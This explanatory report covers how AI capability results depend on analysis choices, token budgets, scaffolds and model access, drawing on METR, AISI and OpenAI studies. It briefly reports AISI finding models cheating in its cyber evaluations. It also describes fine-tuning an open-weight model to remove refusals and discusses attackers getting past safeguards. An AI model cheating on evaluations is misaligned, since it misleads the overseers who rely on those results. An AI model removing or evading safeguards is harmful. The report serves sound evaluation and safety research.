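Different analytic choices can produce different horizons from the same data. In March 2026, METR published an analysis of how much this matters, after finding an error in its own fitting procedure. The procedure had included a penalty that pushed every slope toward zero, which made the curves too flat. For a strong model, which passes most of the tasks in the suite, a flatter curve through the same high success rates falls to 50% at a longer task length. Correcting the error on March 3 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

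The table shows the size of this correction and of the alternatives METR tested. The figures are for recent models, which are the most sensitive.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the mistaken penalty | Up to 20% lower | Generally higher |
| Using another reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Using only private tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, little change for most others | Lower for most |
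| Capping task lengths at eight hours | 10–15% lower | Little change |
| Adjusting for noise in human times | About 30% lower, but anywhere from 0 to 60% is possible | About 20% higher, but anywhere from 0 to 50% is possible |

The choice of curve matters because models sometimes fail very short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length. A curve with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.9 predicts 99.7% success on a one-minute task, so a few such failures count heavily against a steep curve. Fitting therefore produces a flatter curve with a longer 50% horizon. METR showed this by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

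METR tried curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks, curves with no fixed formula, and a version in which all AI models share one slope. To compare them, it left out one task family at a time and checked how well each version predicted the missing results. The shared-slope version predicted them best, and it puts Opus 4.6's time horizon at a little over eight hours instead of 12.

About 15% of the suite is public, including all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems. Without the public tasks, the estimate for Opus 4.6 drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of RE-Bench. Contamination could explain the drop, though Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized the RE-Bench ones. The model is also unusually good at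 other optimization problems of this kind. METR thinks the drop shows how much a handful of tasks can change a horizon estimate, which seems right because the suite has so few long tasks.

METR is least sure about how long the tasks take humans. It estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert guesses fall within a factor of four. The longest estimates are likely to be too high, because some tasks are among the longest only because their length was overestimated, and this makes strong models look stronger than they are.

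To gauge the effect, METR added noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated backward to a dataset with no noise. This method lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The extrapolation is shaky because when METR added about as much noise as the data already contain, the horizon rose by anywhere from 0% to 150%.

METR concludes that reasonable choices generally leave the estimates inside their confidence intervals, and that task selection matters more than analysis choices. That holds for most of these changes made one at a time, but it is less secure when they are combined. Using only private tasks and adjusting for noise gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, at the bottom of the interval, and two of METR's alternative curves bring it slightly below. Most of the changes also move the 50% horizon in the same direction. A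 reader who knows only the interval would expect the true value to be as likely above 12 hours as below it, but METR's own analysis suggests that the reported figure for Opus 4.6 was on the high side.

METR's move to a larger task suite in January offers some reassurance about the intervals. METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models on the chart with the larger suite, and the new estimates generally fell within the old intervals. This check is limited because many tasks appear in both suites.

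### Whether equal jumps mean equal progress

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so a move from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as a move from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested in October 2026 whether these jumps are equally hard for AI models. They replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible one:

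$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the ability of AI model $j$, and $f$ converts human time into difficulty. The data determine the shape of $f$, which is the same for every AI model. If METR's assumption were exactly right, $f$ would be a straight line.

The slope is close to one over most of the range but close to zero between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in this region are about equally hard for AI models, even though some take people 15 times as long as others. A small improvement can therefore move a model through the whole region, and raising its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

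The statisticians also fitted a fuller version that gives each task its own difficulty and allows for related tasks and correlated attempts. On task families held out from fitting, both versions had better average scores than METR's shared-slope curve on all 12 measures. The statisticians looked most closely at six AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for some of these the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. METR's bootstrap fits the same type of curve to every resample, so its intervals can't show whether that type of curve has the wrong shape.

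METR knew of this weakness and wrote in its January note that a flexible curve would be better, but that the suite had too few tasks to fit one for each AI model. METR's own attempts with separate curves had brought no improvement. Nguyen and Fithian avoided this problem by fitting one curve shape to all the models together.

Their correction matters most for older models such as GPT-4o. For current models, the concern is that nobody knows the shape of $f$ beyond 30 hours. Another flat stretch there would make horizons rise sharply with little change in ability, and a steep stretch would make them stall while models kept improving.

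Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the ability scores $\alpha_j$ directly and found that, after rescaling, they were almost identical to METR's original estimates. So the chart may track ability on these tasks well even where its labels in minutes and hours are inaccurate. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, takes the objection further, arguing that no existing measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. On that view, the trend is exponential in the chart's units, but capability itself may or may not be growing exponentially. The objection also applies to ability scores, because their scale is arbitrary too.

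### Why the trend is more reliable than the points

Many errors that affect individual horizons do not change the doubling time. Suppose the best models went from a horizon of one hour to eight hours in 18 months. That is three doublings, or one every six months. If every human completion time was overestimated by a factor of two, the true change was from half an hour to four hours, which is still three doublings.

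An error that grows with task length, however, changes the estimated doubling time. If the short times are right but the long ones are double their true values, the time horizon actually rose from one hour to four, which is two doublings, or one every nine months.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this in November by carrying the uncertainty in human times through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The individual horizons were less stable. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

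Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a person giving up after five hours is evidence that the task takes longer than five hours. METR excludes failed attempts, reasoning that people often failed for unrelated reasons. Including them is one of the few changes that raise recent horizons, and it could offset much of the reduction from the noise adjustment.

The reanalysis could not test whether METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks. Doing so would make long tasks look shorter than they are, which could distort the trend. The January note acknowledges a METR colleague's related point that most of the longer tasks have no human baselines, so a consistent error in guessing their lengths could have led METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

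METR's researcher argues that the main result of the original paper is the long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months, ahead of any single model's horizon. The evidence supports that ranking. The chart is therefore better suited to questions about the pace of progress than to decisions about one model, which is what a capability threshold usually concerns. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because the models attempted the same tasks. Even so, the researcher sees little point in asking whether a new model's horizon is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

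### How readers misread the chart

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long people need to complete them. The most common mistake is to read it as the length of time that an AI system can work by itself. A model that succeeds at a task usually finishes several times faster than a person would. Each task must also be a single piece of work, so solving a thousand one-hour math problems counts as repeating a one-hour task rather than completing a thousand-hour one.

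Readers also apply the number to work that METR did not test. The January note reports that horizons are similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Even within software, the human times come from people who are new to the project, so an eight-hour task would take a newly hired contractor a day but might take an experienced employee much less time.

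Coast FM's news story *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (February 2026) attributed to METR the finding that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. That figure is the doubling time for the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's researcher warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work people can hand over, because an AI system that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. Some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need around 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves.

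The reported doubling time varies from story to story. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives four months for the original chart, while Coast FM gives seven. The seven-month figure is the trend since 2019. The four-month figure is close to the recent pace, since METR's researcher put growth in the nine months after the original paper at about sixfold, or a doubling every three and a half months. A reader who projects two years ahead from a 12-hour horizon would get about 130 hours with a seven-month doubling time and about 770 with a four-month one.

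Cotra's forecast shows how hard it is to use the chart this way, even for someone who knows its limits. In January 2026, Cotra expected the best horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a range from 15 to 40. After the Opus 4.6 result in February, Cotra, who now works at METR, raised the guess to over 100 hours. Cotra based the revision less on the 12-hour estimate itself than on the number of long tasks the model had solved and on projects outside the suite, such as a compiler that AI agents had written.

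### Longer tasks, and work that resists scoring

METR published new results on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on work relevant to speeding up AI research, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment.

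In one of the judgment tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is about to join the Berkeley faculty, welcomed the shift toward such tasks and was not surprised by the results.

Longer tasks solve the shortage of tasks at the top of the old suite, but Cotra raises a difficulty with extending the scale indefinitely. One person usually has to do a one-hour debugging job from start to finish, whereas a month of software work often splits into pieces that several people can do at once, and a year of it nearly always does. If AI agents can reliably divide work this way, a model with an 80-hour horizon might already be able to make steady progress on much larger projects, and the horizon would no longer measure what it can do. Cotra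 doubts that this would work fully, because splitting up a project cleanly is itself a long task.

In a recent criticism from outside METR, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google released on how their staff use AI. One extrapolation, which converts scores on an index of many benchmarks into METR-style hours, puts the best 80% horizon on September 1 at 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

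The 26.7-hour figure is not a METR measurement, and METR had already said that horizons across all economically valuable work would probably range over several orders of magnitude. It had also found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when scoring is automatic. A large gap between test tasks and office work is therefore consistent with METR's results, but the gap is strong evidence against reading the chart as a forecast of what AI can do in an ordinary research job.

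Naam also claims that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If correct, this would be a more serious problem than Naam's other claim, because METR defends the chart by pointing to the trend. But at the recent pace, the horizon doubles only about once in four months. An error of a factor of two in either estimate could hide a doubling or make one appear, so the comparison needs either a longer period or internal estimates much more precise than METR's.

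## How results change with token budget and scaffold

Testers of AI agents, including METR, usually stop each run at a set number of tokens (words or parts of words) and count an unfinished task as a failure. The choice of token budget can change a score much more than chance does. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) gave a small language model 1,319 grade-school math problems and changed only the maximum length of its answers. With a limit of eight tokens, the model scored 0.08% because every answer was cut off. With 1,024 tokens, it scored 93.18%. With 256 tokens, 59% of the answers hit the limit and the model scored 52%, which could be mistaken for mediocre ability. Verma recommends publishing the share of runs that hit the limit alongside every score.

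Dangerous capability tests allow far more tokens, but their tasks are also longer. An agent that attacks a practice network has to run commands, read the results and try again when something fails, and the text from every step counts toward the token budget.

### One long attempt or several short ones

Test-time compute is the computing that a trained model uses while it works on a task. Testers can increase it by letting one run continue for longer, which gives the agent time to explore, check its work and fix mistakes. They can also start several independent runs and count the task as solved if any of them succeeds, as pass@k does.

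Let $F(t)$ be the chance that a single run solves a particular task within $t$ tokens. One run with the whole budget $B$ succeeds with probability $F(B)$. If testers split the budget equally among $k$ runs, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - \big(1 - F(B/k)\big)^k$$

A budget of 10 million tokens could be used for one long run or ten runs of 1 million tokens each. If a task takes at least 5 million tokens, only the long run could solve it. Another task may depend on starting with the right idea, so that a run has a 10% chance of solving it in the first million tokens and only a 20% chance by 10 million. In that case, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten short runs succeeds, compared with 20% for the long run.

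### Why a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks

For each of 289 tasks, 211 from METR's software suite and 78 from AISI's own cyber suite, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for the successful run that used the fewest tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that the tokens needed rise with the time a skilled person would take, following a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. Doubling that time therefore multiplies the tokens needed by between 1.6 and 2.

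Under a fixed budget, agents run out of tokens on the longest tasks first but get a full attempt at the short ones. This distorts a time horizon more than an average score, because the horizon depends on where success falls off as tasks get longer. The Last Ones, one of AISI's practice networks, involves a simulated 32-step corporate attack. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

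The relationship is only approximate. AISI has tested it in two fields and found wide variation around the trend. The human times are also uncertain. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an earlier AISI report, estimates in its abstract that the same network attack takes 14 expert hours. AISI also says that a one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. These round numbers are too imprecise for setting a budget, and they grow faster than the fitted law predicts. A 40-hour week is 2,400 minutes, so the law implies at most a 2,400-fold increase in tokens from a one-minute task to a week-long one, whereas an increase from thousands to billions is roughly a millionfold.

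### Seven benchmarks at large budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, is the fullest test of these effects. It used five benchmarks to test six models: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. All six used the same simple scaffold, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. When the text of a run grew past 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model so that the run could continue.

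Each model made ten attempts at each task, five under each of two feedback conditions. In one condition, the model received feedback on whether each submitted answer was correct, and the run ended at the first fully correct one. In the other, it received only a message that its answer "has been saved". In both conditions, it could submit up to 999 answers, but a run ended early if the model kept giving the same one. McFadyen and colleagues also reused AISI data from two cyber benchmarks, with ten models on 71 short hacking challenges and five models on The Last Ones. Those runs all included feedback on success.

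The results take the form of capability curves, which plot a model's score against the token budget. If run $i$ earns a final score of $s_i$ and first reaches it after $\kappa_i$ tokens, the curve for $N$ runs is

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$ equals 1 if run $i$ reached its score within $t$ tokens and 0 otherwise. For tasks that a model either solves or fails, $S(t)$ is the share of runs that succeeded within $t$ tokens. One set of long runs therefore also gives the score at every smaller budget.

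The table shows the gain from raising the token budget above the usual published level. Gains are in percentage points, except for HealthBench, where they are in points on its own scale. The ± figures show variation across models.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Increase in budget | Average gain | Models still improving at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3M to 10M | 1.3 ± 1.0 | All six |
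| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16M to 30M | 0.3 ± 0.3 | Four, in at least one feedback condition |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1M to 10M | 11.7 ± 11.0 | Most of the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 to 5M | 11.9 ± 10.4 | Two, in at least one feedback condition |
| HealthBench (clinical reasoning) | 100 | 16,000 to 10M | 0.3 ± 0.4 | None |

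On the hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million. The other two had leveled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably because it could get no further and Claude Mythos Preview probably because it had already completed most of the steps.

The gain on TerminalBench is small partly because of the token budget it was measured from. The benchmark's public leaderboard limits time instead of tokens, and its limits range from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes. McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain from the token equivalent of the longest limit, although most tasks have a much shorter one. AISI's July post starts from 1 million tokens and reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks by 10 million. Both results can be accurate, but they give very different impressions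 of how much budgets matter.

The label "still improving" is also sensitive to chance. McFadyen and colleagues apply it when the last doubling of the token budget adds at least 0.3 points, or one point per tenfold increase. With 12 FrontierMath tasks and ten runs of each, a single success in that last doubling adds 0.8 points, which is enough to meet the threshold. Newer models may also have seen some of the public FrontierMath problems in training. The FrontierMath results are therefore suggestive at best, and the larger hacking suite gives firmer evidence.

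A score that stops rising as the token budget grows doesn't establish a limit on a model's ability. On HealthBench, for example, all six models' scores leveled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. But when McFadyen and colleagues divided the full budget among ten separate runs, the share of tasks on which a model reached a middling score rose from 50% to 78%. The same change raised success on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. The gains were only three to six points on the other three benchmarks, where the agent has to build on its own earlier work. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

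The rule for ending runs may also have flattened some curves. Without feedback, at least 92% of runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended because the model kept repeating an answer. Most of these runs stopped before using their full budget, and a scaffold that pushed the model toward new approaches might have used more of it.

### What the budget does to the cyber trend

Using a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI earlier estimated that the 80% time horizon of the best models on its hacking challenges was doubling every 4.7 months. In July it estimated the horizons again with 50 million tokens per task, and the horizon at the frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

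That sevenfold increase is about 2.8 doublings. At the earlier pace, 13 months of new models would produce the same increase as giving current models the larger budget.

The larger budget also made the trend for models from the past year about 60% steeper, because newer cyber models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. McFadyen and colleagues found the same pattern on TerminalBench and FrontierMath, but little sign of it on the other three benchmarks. As an illustration, a 60% steeper trend would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months, although the 4.7-month figure covers a longer period. The 60% figure can't be assumed to apply to biology or general office work.

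Each trend describes progress at a particular level of spending per task, so neither is the true trend. AISI points out that the cost per token is falling, so attackers can afford larger token budgets over time. Both trends are fitted only to frontier models, and the steeper one covers only a year of them, so its slope is estimated from few data points.

### When a fixed-budget score is a lower bound

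AISI describes a score as a lower bound if the capability curve is still rising when the test stops. This is nearly true by definition for the curves above, because they plot each run's best answer so far and so can never fall. But the score may not be a lower bound on what a real user could get if that user can't recognize the best answer.

The feedback condition assumes a perfect checker. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25 points when the model learned whether each one was right, compared with 9 when it did not. Even the 9-point gain depends on someone picking out the right answer, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any submission was correct. When they scored only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Success rates did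 not change on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct answer kept it. A small pilot suggested that having another AI model choose among the answers could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

Assuming a perfect checker is reasonable for much of hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether an attempt worked. But a novice following a laboratory protocol may misread the result, so the best of many answers is an upper estimate of what the novice would get from the model, and the first or last answer is closer to actual use. McFadyen and colleagues similarly say that correctness feedback is most realistic where code execution or formal proof can verify an answer.

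Other errors can push a fixed-budget score above the model's real ability. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Grader mistakes also add up over repeated attempts. If a grader accepts a share $q$ of wrong answers and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false pass in $N$ wrong attempts is $1-(1-q)^N$. The AI grader for Humanity's Last Exam passed one of 2,186 wrong answers, and at that rate ten wrong attempts would produce a false pass about 0.5% of the time. If the grader passed 5% of wrong answers, that chance would rise to about 40%.

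A fixed-budget score is a good lower bound on what an attacker who can check success could achieve with the model, provided that testers have read the transcripts and allowed for chance. In cyber tests, success can usually be checked, and the main danger is underestimating the model. In fields where success can't be checked quickly, testers need to report both the model's best answer and the one a user would probably have chosen.

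### How much the scaffold matters

The evidence on scaffolds is less consistent. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that scaffolds (or "harnesses") have large effects. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-Bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Another leaderboard recorded differences of up to 48 points for a single model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites an older comparison in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 33% to 62.2% on a coding benchmark when testers put more effort into elicitation.

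*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found much smaller effects. It ran three models under three scaffolds on a revised set of coding tasks. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the choice of model 2.7%, and the task 32%. For two of the models, the scaffold barely changed the score. The third, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower with one scaffold than with the other two.

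Part of the disagreement may come from the budget. The choice of scaffold had a large effect on token use in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. Kimi K3, for example, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under one scaffold and 2.6 million under another. Both scaffolds reach about the same score with a generous budget, but with a tight one, the less efficient scaffold would run out of tokens first and score lower. The standard scaffold in the Opus 4.5 comparison came from a leaderboard that also limits the number of turns, so the limit may explain some of that 9.5-point gap.

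Small samples also exaggerate some of the differences. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by 27 points, but this was a difference of only four tasks on a 15-task test. Rerunning another model with the same settings moved its score by two tasks.

Scaffolds can also change which model ranks higher. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings agree across scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of web browsing, with an interval from near zero to 0.58. Testers therefore can't assume that a scaffold effect measured on coding tasks will hold elsewhere. The paper recommends using several scaffolds to evaluate the model itself. If a product ships with one scaffold, testing the model with that scaffold is enough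 to describe the product, but an attacker with programming access can build another.

### Tuning on some tasks and testing on others

Finding a good prompt or scaffold takes trial and error, which can inflate the reported score. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, each with a true success rate of 30%, and testers try all of them on 40 tasks. If chance affects each result independently, the best of the ten will score about 41% on average, and the extra 11 points will come from luck rather than better elicitation.

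In July 2025, AISI standardized how its teams run these experiments. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist under which researchers must set a baseline, decide what kind of analysis they will do, run a pilot, and prevent information about the test tasks from leaking into the tuning. They also fix gross failures, give the model suitable tools, and try prompting techniques that might help. Researchers report the changes that did not work as well as those that did, because otherwise readers cannot tell how many setups were tried before the final one.

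Later guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that testers explore by hand on two to five tasks, tune on 70% to 80% of the set, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. Testers should not look at the final tasks while tuning. METR (2024) had already said that testers may repair spurious failures in the final test, meaning those caused by the setup. If a failure reflects a real weakness of the model, testers may work on it using the development tasks but must leave it uncorrected in the final test.

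Scoring only the held-out tasks makes the final score less precise. A suite of 71 tasks would leave 14 to 21, and a 12-task set like the FrontierMath one would leave two or three. At a success rate of 30%, the 95% margin is plus or minus 20 points on 20 tasks, compared with 11 on all 71. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb because tuning requires a certain number of tasks rather than a certain share, so large suites can keep a larger share for the final test. The only good solution for small suites is to write more tasks.

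AISI also uses elicitation to represent attackers with different levels of technical skill, knowledge of the field and access to computing. A result from a basic prompt and a small token budget can represent a casual user, and one from a tuned scaffold and a large token budget can represent a well-funded group. Both are useful if the report states which kind of attacker each result represents.

### Choosing a budget and paying for it

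Large token budgets cost less than their size suggests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports an average cost of about $10 per run with a limit of 50 million tokens, and a maximum below $60. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

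AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. Matching the gain from a 20-fold increase, from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, would therefore take another 20-fold increase, to 1 billion tokens per run. At the same price, each run would cost roughly $200. That is expensive for a suite of tasks with repeats, but a criminal group might pay it for a single valuable target.

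Irregular suggests choosing a token budget by the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose runs limited to 2 million tokens cost 50 cents on average and succeed 2% of the time, so each success costs $25. At 10 million tokens, runs cost $2 and succeed 20% of the time, so each success costs $10. At 50 million, they cost $8 and succeed 40% of the time, so each success costs $20. The cost per success is lowest at 10 million tokens, and AISI and Irregular see this minimum as a way to estimate capability without overspending. But it would be the wrong place to stop a safety test, because an attacker willing to pay $20 per success could double the success rate.

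AISI's newer idea fits the purpose better. It is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model solve harder tasks. Below such a budget, a failure is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability. Fifty million tokens is probably too small for the hacking challenges, since every model was still improving at that budget and AISI reports higher scores for the latest models above 100 million.

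AISI also hopes to forecast scores at high token budgets from runs at lower ones. Extending the trend in a straight line is risky. In the earlier report on The Last Ones, scores showed no plateau up to 100 million tokens, but McFadyen and colleagues found that two of the five models in a different set had leveled off on the same task. A success rate also can't exceed 100%, so any upward trend must eventually flatten.

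### What to report with a score

A useful report would give the score at several token budgets and say how much the last doubling added. It would also state how many runs hit the token limit, what each run cost, how many attempts the model had, and whether it was told if its answers were right. It would name the scaffold and describe how the testers tuned it. An invented result might read: "The model solved 30% of tasks at 2.5 million tokens, 42% at 10 million and 55% at 50 million. The last doubling added five points, and 20% of runs hit the token limit. These are averages over five runs per task with one scaffold, in which the model could see whether an attack had worked. A run cost $10 on average." A reader could then judge how much an attacker with more money might achieve, and would not mistake 30% for the most the model can do.

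McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources for the benchmarks in their study, including model reports and leaderboards, and 42 gave no token budget.

### Outdated models in academic papers

Academic papers can also understate AI capabilities because many of them test old models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers from 2022 to 2026 that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other applied fields. For the 12,668 papers it could score, it compared the strongest model in each paper with the strongest one publicly available at the time of the test, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about four points a year.

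The true gap may be smaller. Only 18% of the papers with full text available gave test dates, so for the rest Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed a date 180 days before publication. If the tests took place earlier than that, the best model available at the time was weaker and the gap was narrower. Among the 746 scored papers that gave a date, the median gap was 3.52 points. This may be because the assumed dates are too late or because researchers who record dates also choose newer models, and the audit can't separate the two explanations. The audit also counted an unspecified "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5, and interpreting the name by date instead lowers the overall median gap to 9.01 points.

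The papers' settings are just as hard to recover. Of the full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21% said whether it was on. About half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, so a policymaker who reads that AI fails at some task may be reading about an older model tested with its reasoning switched off. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests, so they don't know how many of the conclusions would fail to hold for a current model.

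A proposed 13-item reporting checklist, intended for journals and funders to require, covers details that existing guidelines mostly leave out, including the exact model version, test date, reasoning mode, tools and scaffold. For dangerous capability tests, it should also include the token budget and the number of attempts.

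## How results depend on safeguards, fine-tuning and access to weights

A larger token budget helps anyone who can run a model, but people differ in which version they can run and whether they can change it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and run or retrain it. On a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained it further, it beat the 20% that OpenAI uses as an approximate baseline for human experts. Someone able to retrain the model could therefore get answers that it would refuse to give an ordinary user.

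### Four kinds of access

| Access condition | Who it represents | What the report must state |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account, safeguards on | A member of the public, including a casual attacker | Which refusals, filters and account checks were active, and how hard testers tried to get past them |
| Version without refusals | An attacker who has got past the safeguards, or a vetted partner with a less restricted version | How this version differs from the public one, and whether filters were off too |
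| Fine-tuning through the developer's service | A customer who trains the model on their own data | What training the service allows, and what checks the developer makes |
| Possession of the weights | Anyone, if the developer published them, or a group that stole them | Whether testers trained the model for harm, in which fields, and with what data, skill and money |

Testers often simulate a successful attack on a model's safeguards by testing a version that doesn't refuse requests. Wallace and colleagues did this with OpenAI's o3 in biology to get an upper estimate of what an attacker could obtain from it. The estimate is high because a real attacker may get past the safeguards only some of the time. In cybersecurity, they used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of requests. gpt-oss never refused in the cybersecurity tests, so switching off refusals would have changed its biology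 scores much more than its cybersecurity scores.

A customer who fine-tunes a model through the developer's service has less freedom than someone with the weights, because the developer can still control the training. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a paper on defenses against harmful retraining, assumes that an attacker with the weights chooses the data, the objective and the amount of training. A thief can do the same things with a model as someone who downloads published weights, but there are far fewer thieves. A reassuring result for a closed model with its safeguards on therefore assumes that nobody steals the weights, and the report should justify that assumption.

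Reports can also fail to separate the effects of these conditions. Anzen Research, a little-known auditor, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on Moonshot's own service with a filter and the reasoning mode on. It also tested the model on an outside host running the official weights, with no filter and the reasoning mode off. The results differed materially, but because the filter and the reasoning mode changed together, readers can't tell how much of the difference came from the filter.

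### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning study

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues assumed the attacker would have machine learning expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They then trained the model as such an attacker might, using OpenAI's most effective internal methods.

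The researchers made one version of the model that almost never refused and kept its general abilities. They also trained versions for two specific kinds of harm. They trained the biology version on biology problems, and the same training taught it to use a web browser better and not to refuse. They trained the cyber version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden string, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. They left out AI self-improvement because they thought the model was far from OpenAI's High threshold in that area and that extra training was unlikely to help much.

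The main comparison was with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High in both fields. In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of four in-house tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built training data for that skill.

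The hacking results barely changed. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Every model scored 0% on five simulated networks unless it received hints. Other ways of improving the cyber results added no more than four points. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too early. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay hidden on a live network probably could not.

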